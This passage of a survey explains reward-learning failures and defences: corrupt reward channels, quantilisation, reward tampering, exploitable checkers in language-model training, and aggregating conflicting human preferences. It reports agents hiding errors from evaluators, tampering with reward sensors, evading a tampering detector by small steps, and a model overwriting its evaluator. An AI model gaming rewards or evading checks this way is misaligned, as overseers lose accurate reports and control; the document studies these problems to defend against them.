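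The two requirements are also in tension. A larger set of features makes the belief model more likely to cover the true one, but it also gives the learner more values to determine from the same feedback. Lang and Forré give conditions that a successful belief model must satisfy, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether a belief model built from a foundation model satisfies them.

### Giving the evaluator a better view

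Developers could also help the evaluator learn more about what happened. Lang and colleagues suggest letting the evaluator question the agent about whatever matters to the reward, for example whether the CUDA installation failed. If the agent answered truthfully, the evaluator would be close to observing everything, and the learner might not need a model of the evaluator's beliefs.

The difficulty is getting truthful answers. An answer is one more observation that the evaluator may be unable to check, so training that rewards answers for looking good gives the agent a reason to say that everything went well. The evaluator needs access to the agent's internal representation of the state, in terms a person can understand. This problem is called eliciting latent knowledge. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in 2021, and Lang and colleagues described it as unsolved in 2024. The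 approach replaces a model of what the evaluator believes with a model of what the agent believes, which isn't obviously easier to obtain.

A less ambitious option is to combine a few labor-intensive evaluations, in which someone inspects the whole run, with many easier ones based on the log. Lang and colleagues cite work by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose on how to balance the two. The balance matters because mixing the ratings may do little to discourage hiding errors. In the original CUDA example, a hidden failure is rated −2 from the log and −5 under full inspection, while a logged failure is rated −4. If the learner averaged the two kinds of rating, evaluators would have to inspect more than two thirds of the hidden failures in full before they scored worse than logged ones.

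A learner could need far fewer full inspections if it used them to correct ratings based only on logs. The ratings from full inspections would have to be labeled as such, and the inspections would have to include enough of the runs whose logs mislead people. The agent must also be unable to predict which runs will be fully inspected, or it could learn to hide errors only in the others.

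## Reward signals that are wrong in some states

A reward can be wrong because an evaluator misreads a log, a sensor breaks, a scoring program has a bug, or an agent interferes with the sensor or the program. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats all of these as one problem, in which the reward that the agent observes differs from the true reward in some states.

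One of their examples is a real agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained in 2016 on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. In another, hypothetical example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then shows the maximum reward.

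Everitt and colleagues describe such cases with a corrupt reward MDP. This is an ordinary finite MDP with true rewards R(s) between 0 and 1, plus a corruption function C that turns the true reward in each state into the observed one:

R_obs(s) = C_s(R(s))

In the shower, where the sensor fails, C_s outputs 1 whatever the true reward R is. In states where the sensor works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. The agent sees only the observed reward R_obs, but its regret depends on R.

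Random noise is a much easier problem because averaging reduces it. If a sensor's errors have a typical size of 0.3 and are as often too high as too low, the average of 100 readings is typically off by only 0.03. But the sensor in the shower shows 1 on every visit, so more visits only make the robot more certain of the wrong value. The robot also seeks out the error, because it looks for the highest reading. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the robot may stay there for good, whereas a robot that wanders at random would spend about 0.1% of its time there.

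### The no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt and colleagues prove that if any reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have. The proof pairs each possible world with one in which the true rewards are reversed.

1. Take any true reward R and any corruption C. In the mirror world, the true reward is R′(s) = 1 − R(s) and the corruption is C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The mirror world is possible too, because nothing has been ruled out.
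2. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, since C′_s(R′(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)).
3. The agent therefore behaves in the same way in both. The two true rewards add up to 1 in every state, so if the agent expects to earn G over t steps in the original world, it expects to earn t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can earn in the original world. The best policy in the mirror world earns t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.
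5. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the world where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

Suppose the robot can spend 100 steps in the kitchen or the shower.

| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward per step | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward in the original world | 0.8 | 0 |
| True reward in the mirror world | 0.2 | 1 |

If the robot stays in the shower, it loses 80 in the original world and nothing in the mirror world. If it stays in the kitchen, the losses are reversed. The smallest loss it can guarantee is 40, which it gets by dividing its time equally between the two rooms.

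Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about biased people has the same structure, with a planner in place of the corruption function. Neither result is surprising, since a learner cannot identify the true reward from data that fit any reward function. Any defence against corrupt rewards therefore has to assume something about where the errors are.

### Why a limit on the errors isn't enough

Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as those where the robot is back in the lab, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. They reject the simpler assumption that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because it fails in both the lagoon and shower examples.

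They also make the environment easy, so that its difficulty can't explain a failure. The agent can get from any state to any other, so there are no traps, and it can stay in any state indefinitely. High rewards are common: at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

Two Bayesian agents can still fail almost completely under these conditions. Both start with probabilities for the possible worlds and update them as they observe rewards. One maximises expected observed reward, while the other treats observed rewards purely as evidence and maximises expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that either agent's average regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states, even if only two states are corrupt.

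Suppose ten risky states have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The second agent visits them all, treats errors as unlikely and stays in the state with an observed reward of 1. But the observations would be the same if that state's true reward were 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 had a true reward of 1. The agent would then receive 0.1 per step for ever when it could receive 1. Making it discount observed rewards of 1 doesn't help, because it would then settle in another state, such as the one showing 0.9, and the error could be there instead.

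This is a worst case, and the agent would assign such a world a low probability. We should still take it seriously because which states are corrupt is related to which states agents prefer. For example, the boat stays in the lagoon because the points there are inflated.

### Learning about a state from other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a robot's reward sensor gives a false reading in the shower, the robot can't use feedback from other states to correct it. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

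They assume that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information, and not on which state the information is about. The agent can then recover the true reward of a state if at least one of two conditions holds:

- It can observe the state's reward from a state that is known to be safe.
- It can observe the state's reward from more than 2q states.

The second condition lets the agent find the true reward by majority vote. If at most two states are corrupt, five observations of the shower's reward from different states include at least three correct ones, which all agree. Once the agent has done this for every state, it can learn to act well enough that its average regret falls to zero. The proof relies on a random walk to reach every state, and its bound on the time required grows exponentially with the distance between states, so it doesn't guarantee fast learning.

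An example with two states shows the difference. Suppose each state has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt, meaning that rewards observed there may be wrong. An ordinary agent observes only the reward of the state it is in. If it observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, it can't rule out that both true rewards are 0, or that both are 1. Now suppose the agent can observe rewards for both states from each state. If it observes 0 for the first and 1 for the second from both, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt.

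Everitt and colleagues use the two conditions to compare three ways of learning what people want. In cooperative IRL, an agent infers the reward from the actions of a person in the same environment. It sees only the person's action in the current state, which is informative mainly about states a few steps away. Each state may therefore be observed from too few states for a majority vote. An agent can also learn from stories, which can satisfy the second condition because they can describe any state and reach the agent almost anywhere. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully, which satisfies the first condition if it happens in the lab.

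They also construct a case in which cooperative IRL fails, with two rooms and an agent whose camera may be faulty in the second. There, the agent always sees the person trying to stay, yet half the time they end up in the first room. The person may want to stay and often fail, or they may want to leave and often fail while the camera shows the wrong action. The person's actions in the first room have no effect, so they provide no further evidence. An agent that considers camera faults unlikely will remain in the second room, possibly against the person's wishes.

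The ranking holds for faulty sensors but not for every kind of error. If most stories glorify revenge, hearing them in many places won't correct the bias. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that handling biased stories and mistaken evaluations requires other assumptions. Sources that disagree with one another are a separate problem.

### Choosing at random among good options

The second remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra information. Jessica Taylor introduced it in 2016 as a way to limit how hard an agent optimises. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least a threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there.

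Suppose that there are N states, of which at most q are corrupt. If high rewards are as common as assumed, at least (1 − δ)N states reach the threshold. At worst, q of these are corrupt and worth nothing, and the others are worth δ. The expected true reward per step is then at least δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)N)). The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and at least 32 states reach it. The agent has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt state, and its average regret is at most 0.06. The two Bayesian agents could have regret close to 1 under the same assumptions. But the bound weakens quickly, to 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and 0.53 if 10% are.

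Ordinary random exploration doesn't offer this protection. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to the same corrupt state. When an agent explores by acting at random, it will usually end up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser chooses between the two states rather than the 100 actions, so it has an even chance of picking the good one.

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a five-by-five grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

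| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning, which favours high values less strictly | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92. The quantilisers had similar observed rewards but usually much higher true rewards. Their results varied widely between runs because a quantiliser that picks the corrupt tile stays on it. With one goal tile and a threshold of 0.8, choosing evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile would have given an average true reward of 0.45, far above the 0.05 in the experiment. The grid has too few good tiles for the bound to apply.

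Most environments don't let an agent earn high rewards by standing still, so the agent has to choose among policies. Choosing at random among the policies with the highest observed returns isn't safe, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues' general version chooses among policies that are rewarded in different states, but it is impractical because it has to evaluate every fixed policy first.

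In the boat race, circling scored only about 20% more than winning. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantiliser could give up that 20% and choose from many winning policies. For language models, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes generating several responses and still picking the one with the highest score, but subtracting a penalty from the learned reward for unusual responses, on which that reward is least reliable.

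### Detecting corrupt states

The errors are easier to find if the true reward changes gradually from state to state. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between the states, and that the observed rewards of corrupt states violate this limit more than those of any other states. Its algorithm removes the states with the largest violations one at a time until no violations remain.

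In one grid, the true reward rose from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal, but two corner tiles with a true reward of 6 had an observed reward of 11. A standard agent went to a corner and earned a true return of 48. An agent using the detection algorithm reached the maximum of 64, but needed 1.8 times as many episodes as an agent that saw the true rewards. The designer has to supply a suitable distance measure, which requires knowing roughly how quickly the true reward can change.

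### When the agent can change the signal

A corrupt reward MDP has a fixed corruption function, so the shower is faulty before the robot arrives. In reward tampering, the agent itself interferes with the process that produces its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, by changing the function's code or the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the function's inputs, for instance by covering a camera. The boat exploited a scoring rule that worked as programmed, so it did neither.

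On one definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. One way to look for such goals is to draw a diagram with arrows showing what influences what. Tampering with something can be an instrumental goal only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision through that thing to the reward. The diagram can therefore rule out such a goal but can't prove that it exists.

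One of their solutions is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each diamond it brings to a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. It could collect more reward in future by rewriting the function to reward rocks, but under the current function, the rocks in that plan still count against it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that their solutions avoid the incentive to tamper by removing causal links.

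*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies decoupling to tampering. A supervisor rates how much they approve of an action, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the agent maximises immediate approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating.

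Suppose an agent works half the time and presses a button the other half. The supervisor rates working 1 and pressing 0, but each press adds 100 to the next rating that arrives. If the agent learns from ratings of its own actions, working averages 1 and pressing averages 100. With decoupled approval, half the ratings of each action are inflated, so working averages 51 and pressing averages 50. Working still has the higher average.

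Uesato and colleagues prove that this works whenever tampering adds the same amount to every possible rating. The guarantee fails if tampering favours particular actions, for example by giving high ratings only to requests for more power.

The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by pushing the blocks.

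| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards that it couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |
| Rewards shown by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |

Agents sometimes disturb the blocks even without an incentive, as the first row shows, and decoupling reduced tampering to the level in that row. Most of the improvement came from learning from immediate approval, which gives the agent no reason to prepare for tampering later. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well human supervisors would do.

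The detector missed no cases when Uesato and colleagues tried it on another agent that tampered. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

*MONA* (2025) develops the same approach for exploits that take several steps. The agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. Preparing an exploit then brings no extra reward unless the overseer approves of the preparation, but the agent can still get reward from an exploit that takes a single step.

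Tampering may do more lasting damage in agents that improve their own code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions inherit any change to the code that evaluates them, so the effects can build up.

### Exploitable errors in the training of language models

Developers train reasoning models on automatic checks partly because they expect these checks to be hard to exploit. But a checker that accepts certain wrong answers rewards the model every time it gives them.

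Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, after adding errors to a perfect checker. Random errors mostly just slowed training. The results were much worse when the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that accuracy was 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

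When "Certainly" earned the reward, the model opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but when "python" earned it, the model wrote imitation code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depends on how common the rewarded habit is at the start and on whether it goes with right or wrong answers. The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, although it initially made fewer errors.

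Using the perfect checker at every tenth step largely fixed the milder failures, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Similar failures occur with checkers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve stock opening phrases. Of the outputs from a model trained against this judge, 94.26% were just "Thought Process:". In another study, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator did so 99.9% of the time and solved 1.2% of its programming problems.

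Yet errors can persist without doing measurable harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming tasks with either about three tests per task or about a hundred. The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly accepted programs in the main experiment had real bugs. But on new tasks, the two groups differed by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs was no higher at the end of training than at the start, which suggests that the models were rewarded for mistakes they already made but didn't learn to make more of them. The training lasted only 400 steps, and larger models or longer training might give a different result.

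Gupta and Joshi conclude that the most important factor is whether a model can find and reproduce an error in the reward. The earlier theory assumed that agents visit every state and so find every error. Their conclusion refines it for language models, because training can only reinforce what a model already sometimes does.

Researchers disagree about how much wrong answer keys harm training. These keys reward particular mistakes but give the model no general trick to exploit. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable drops in performance even with 20–30% of the answers wrong and finds no safe level. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports little drop with up to 30% wrong in most settings, and finds that Qwen models tolerate 70% wrong answers in mathematics and science. Tolerance seems to depend heavily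 on the model and the subject.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on a small text version of the boat race without telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The laps also earned more observed reward, 24.07 compared with 9.43, so GPT-5-mini's loop was partly a failure to find the better strategy. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on several such tasks, the gap between observed and true reward grew.

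Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models. In one, researchers trained a judge to reject the phrases that had fooled it, which cut its wrong approvals from an average of 655 to 42. A new search then found other phrases that fooled the improved judge 8.75% to 31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi also note that no theory yet predicts how exploitable errors affect the usual training method for reasoning models, and suggest Everitt and colleagues' work on corrupt rewards as a starting point.

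## Evaluators and data sources that disagree

A learned reward can be wrong even when every evaluator answers honestly and nothing has corrupted the signal. Suppose 60% of evaluators slightly prefer response A to response B, valuing A at 1 and B at 0. The other 40% strongly prefer B, valuing B at 10 and A at 0. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a reward fitted to the pooled data ranks A above B. But B has the higher average value, at 4 compared with 0.6 for A.

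Mistakes would help here, because their frequency indicates how strong a preference is. If the evaluators are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the 60% who prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who prefer B almost never pick A. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, so the learned reward ranks B first. If β is above about 1.6, the evaluators make too few mistakes for this to happen, and the learned reward ranks A first.

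The averages make sense only if we can compare one person's units with another's. If we rescaled everyone's values to run from 0 to 1, A would average 0.6 and B only 0.4. We can't tell from the choices which scale is right, because they depend only on the product of β and the difference in value.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. In pooled data, this includes who made each comparison. It also includes the instructions evaluators received, because developers often combine comparisons of responses' helpfulness with comparisons of their harmlessness. Random mistakes are also hidden context, as is the date of a comparison if the person's wishes have changed between comparisons.

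In one example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which makes it slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule:

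Borda count of a = average over all options b of P(a preferred to b).

Here P is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers a to b. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can assign any value to any option. It holds because the best-fitting reward must correctly predict each option's total wins, since otherwise raising or lowering that option's reward would improve the fit. An option's predicted wins rise with its reward, so the option with more wins must have the higher reward.

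The ranking of two options can therefore depend on a third. Suppose we add a response C, and the 60% prefer A to B and B to C. The table shows each response's average win rate against the other two for two possible rankings by the 40%.

| Response | The 40% rank them B, A, C | The 40% rank them B, C, A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 |

Each evaluator's preference between A and B is the same in both columns, but A comes first in one and B in the other. If the 40% really rank the responses B, A, C, they can get B to the top by pretending to prefer C to A. Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, to show more generally that evaluators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

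If evaluators instead reported numerical values on a shared scale, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average value of each option, 4 for B and 0.6 for A.

Distributional preference learning addresses hidden context by estimating a range of possible values for each response rather than a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters, because the same response seems good in some comparisons and bad in others. In a test on pooled comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, without labels showing which were which, the method identified responses on which the two aims conflict.

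This also helped against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to answer harmful requests. Many work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored responses cautiously, giving more weight to the low end of each range, the reward model preferred jailbroken responses much less often. The method can show that evaluators disagree, but a designer still has to decide how cautious to be. In the opening example, too much caution could rule out B because 60% of people see no value in it.

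### How much average welfare a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a method can fall short of the best average outcome. They assume that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and is Boltzmann-rational, with the same β for everyone. A method's distortion is the largest value that this ratio can take in any population, given unlimited comparisons:

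average value of the best policy / average value of the learned policy.

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average value they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Let β = 5, and suppose that 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. The average value is 0.2 for the special response and 0.08 for each of the others. Yet every response wins about half of its comparisons with any other, so the special one can't be identified from the data. If there are many responses, a method will almost never find it.

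The cause is that weak preferences have too much influence. A difference in value of 0.1 raises the rate at which someone picks the better response from 50% to 62%. A difference of 1 raises it to 99%, which is only four times as large an effect for a preference ten times as strong. Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is 1.08 for β = 1, about 2.5 for β = 5 and about 5 for β = 10. The loss is small when people choose noisily and grows as their choices become more consistent.

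Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy on how often one response is preferred to another, without fitting a reward function. The table gives their bounds for large β.

| Method | Distortion if the policy can be anything | Distortion if the policy must stay close to a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β, and unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs |
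| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Lower limit for any method | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The last column is closer to how developers usually train language models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. The distortion figures are worst cases over all possible populations, so they don't measure how much real users lose.

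### Sources that are wrong about a shared goal

Sources can also disagree because some of them misjudge a goal that everyone shares. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that receives labels from M sources, which may be people, other models or simple rules. In each of K rounds, the agent makes one run and a fixed reference policy makes another, and every source says which run is better. An ideal evaluator would prefer the agent's run with probability p*, but source m does so with probability p_m. Every source has the same deviation budget ω:

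Σ |p_m − p*| ≤ ω, summed over the K rounds.

The sources may deviate in different ways, and their errors may depend on what has already happened. Regret here is the difference between how often the ideal evaluator would prefer the best policy's runs to the reference runs and how often it would prefer the agent's runs to them, summed over all rounds.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, Shi and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω, where K is the number of rounds, M is the number of sources, and ω is the total deviation over all rounds. If their algorithm knows the transition probabilities, its regret is at most about √(K/M) + ω. Extra sources reduce the first term by averaging out random errors, but they don't reduce ω. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the first term is 50, so extra sources stop helping much once ω reaches about 50, an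 average deviation of only half a percentage point per round.

To see why nothing can remove the ω term, suppose that the ideal evaluator favours one of two actions by ω/K, while every source answers at random. This stays within the permitted budget. However many sources there are, the learner has no evidence about which action is better, so it picks the wrong one half the time and loses about ω/2 in total.

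Treating all the labels as ideal can lead to much higher regret, about ω√K in a case that Shi and colleagues construct. In the example above, a budget of 10 would give a regret of about 1,000, compared with about 60 for their algorithm. The simple learner allows for random noise but not for systematic error, so it places too much confidence in a biased estimate and acts on it for many rounds. Their algorithm limits this by giving less weight to rounds with higher uncertainty, but the designer has to supply an upper limit for ω.

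When the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, the bound gains another term that grows with √K, however many sources there are. All the sources judge the same run, so adding sources provides no more evidence about how the environment works.

The analysis assumes one correct goal, and Shi and colleagues leave genuine differences in values to future work. If we took the 60% in the opening example as ideal, the other 40% would deviate as much as possible in every comparison of A and B. Their total deviation would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

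### Learning whom to trust

If a source is consistently wrong, the learner can use its answers by reversing them. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each expert k a trust value α_k and learn it together with the reward:

P(expert k prefers A to B) = sigmoid(α_k × (G(A) − G(B))).

A positive α_k means the expert tends to favour the better trajectory, a value near zero means the expert's answers are close to random, and a negative value means the expert tends to favour the worse one.

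The data alone cannot determine which experts are reversed, because changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices the same. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable experts outnumber reversed ones. They start with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero everywhere, so the first updates follow the majority. Experts who agree with the resulting reward then gain trust, and those who oppose it end up with negative trust.

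They simulated four experts 200 times for each mixture below. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction.

| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting at zero makes the method follow the majority, even when the majority is wrong. A large random start gives the reward a direction before any expert has influenced it, and training may then reinforce that direction.

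Hosseini and colleagues also trained agents on simulated control tasks. In one, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four experts was reversed. Their agent succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. An agent trained with a standard method that weighted all the experts equally almost never succeeded. On a walking task with two reliable and two random experts, adding a reversed expert helped more than adding another random one. With 500 comparisons, the average return was 533 with the reversed expert and 263 with the extra random one, but the gap had closed by 3,000 comparisons.

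The method can do harm if the disagreement is about values. In the opening example, it could classify the 40% as reversed and count their strong preference for B as evidence for A. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing dissenters may override valid minority views.

### Combining different types of feedback

Demonstrations, comparisons and statements about what someone wants can also conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but usually chooses cake. She may have said so to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation, so the learner doesn't know which source to believe.

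The usual Bayesian method multiplies the probabilities that each reward function gives to the two pieces of evidence. This works if the learner has correct models of how Alice talks and how she chooses. If a model is wrong, the result can be absurd, as in this example with equal initial probabilities:

| What Alice really wants | Probability of what she said | Probability of what she chose | Product |
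|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.95 | 0.0001 | 0.000095 |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.95 | 0.000095 |
| Pasta | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

After rescaling the products to add up to 1, the learner assigns a 93% probability to Alice wanting pasta, which neither source suggested. Each model gives the other's most likely option a probability near zero, so pasta has the largest product even though both models give it a low probability.

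Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer that the learner become less certain when its sources conflict. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), takes one reward function inferred from each source and produces a distribution over reward functions.

1. Choose a random share, such as 30%, and simulate a set of runs in which that share comes from an agent optimising the first reward and the rest from an agent optimising the second.
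2. Use maximum causal entropy IRL to find a single reward that explains the whole set.
3. Repeat with other random shares to get more rewards.

Every reward in the distribution leads to behaviour that is, on average, a mixture of the behaviour under the two original rewards. If both originals make a household robot use soap to wash dishes, so does every reward in the distribution. An agent that follows any of these rewards also gets at least as much true reward as one that follows the worse of the two originals, but this guarantee is weak if both originals are badly wrong.

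A variant, MIRD-IF, combines some weights from one source with others from the second, which allows for errors in individual parts of a reward. In a cooking example, both sources give pasta a value of 1, but one gives cake a value of 3 and the other gives toast a value of 3. Under MIRD, Alice wants either cake or toast, so a cautious agent should make dough, which it can use for both. MIRD-IF also allows for the possibility that both high values are mistakes and Alice wants pasta, so the agent should keep the flour. The MIRD agent gets more done, but the MIRD-IF agent is safer if the sources are wrong in different places. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods only in a small kitchen grid, and producing each reward requires a complete run of IRL.

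*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) makes Bayesian combination fast enough for larger problems. It uses a separate behavioural model for each of four types of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. For example, the model of stops assumes that a supervisor becomes more likely to interrupt as the agent's mistakes add up. A neural network then uses all the feedback at once to estimate a reward and its uncertainty for each state and action. The designer doesn't have to weight each type of feedback, although the behavioural models still contain assumptions about how noisy people are.

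On two small grids, learning from all four types of feedback together gave 100% and 95% of the return of an agent trained on the true reward, while averaging four separately learned rewards gave 55% and 47%. But in Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone gave 116% and all four types together gave 94%. The combined learner usually received more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues gave every learner the same total amount, a single informative type often did better on the grids than a mix of several.

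They then tested what happens when the assumptions about feedback are wrong. On two grids, they made the comparisons or demonstrations noisier than the learner assumed, added noise to the ratings, or made the supervisor stop the agent at a different rate than expected. With errors in the comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its usual performance, and learners that relied only on the affected type lost more. But when the demonstrations were noisier than assumed, the combined learner kept only 38% on one grid and 50% on the other. Errors in all four types at once reduced its performance about as much, so the demonstrations seem to have caused most of that loss.

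A likely reason is that the learner treats every action in a demonstration as evidence, so an error in the reliability it assigns to the demonstrator affects how it interprets every action. The tests used simulated feedback and mostly varied the amount of noise. They didn't include a consistent conflict like Alice's. MAVRL still multiplies probabilities, so it has no special protection against such a conflict.

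### Should one reward represent everyone?

Even if every person has a consistent ranking, the group may not. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

No single reward function can reproduce these choices. A win rate of two thirds has log-odds of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the function would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. These three differences must add up to 0 for any reward function, but here they add up to 2.08. The best-fitting function gives all three responses the same score and so predicts a win rate of one half in every comparison.

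Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this problem depends on the detail a reward model can see. A typical reward model first converts a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then calculates a score from it. Responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward's excess error in predicting choices, compared with a predictor that knows the exact win rates, is the sum of two parts:

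excess error = embedding loss + agreement cost.

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, and the agreement cost comes from preferences that no single reward can fit. If the embedding in the example can't distinguish A from C, it hides the cycle, but the model then wrongly predicts that people choose between those two at random. A more detailed embedding distinguishes all three responses and reveals the cycle, but in this example the total error stays the same.

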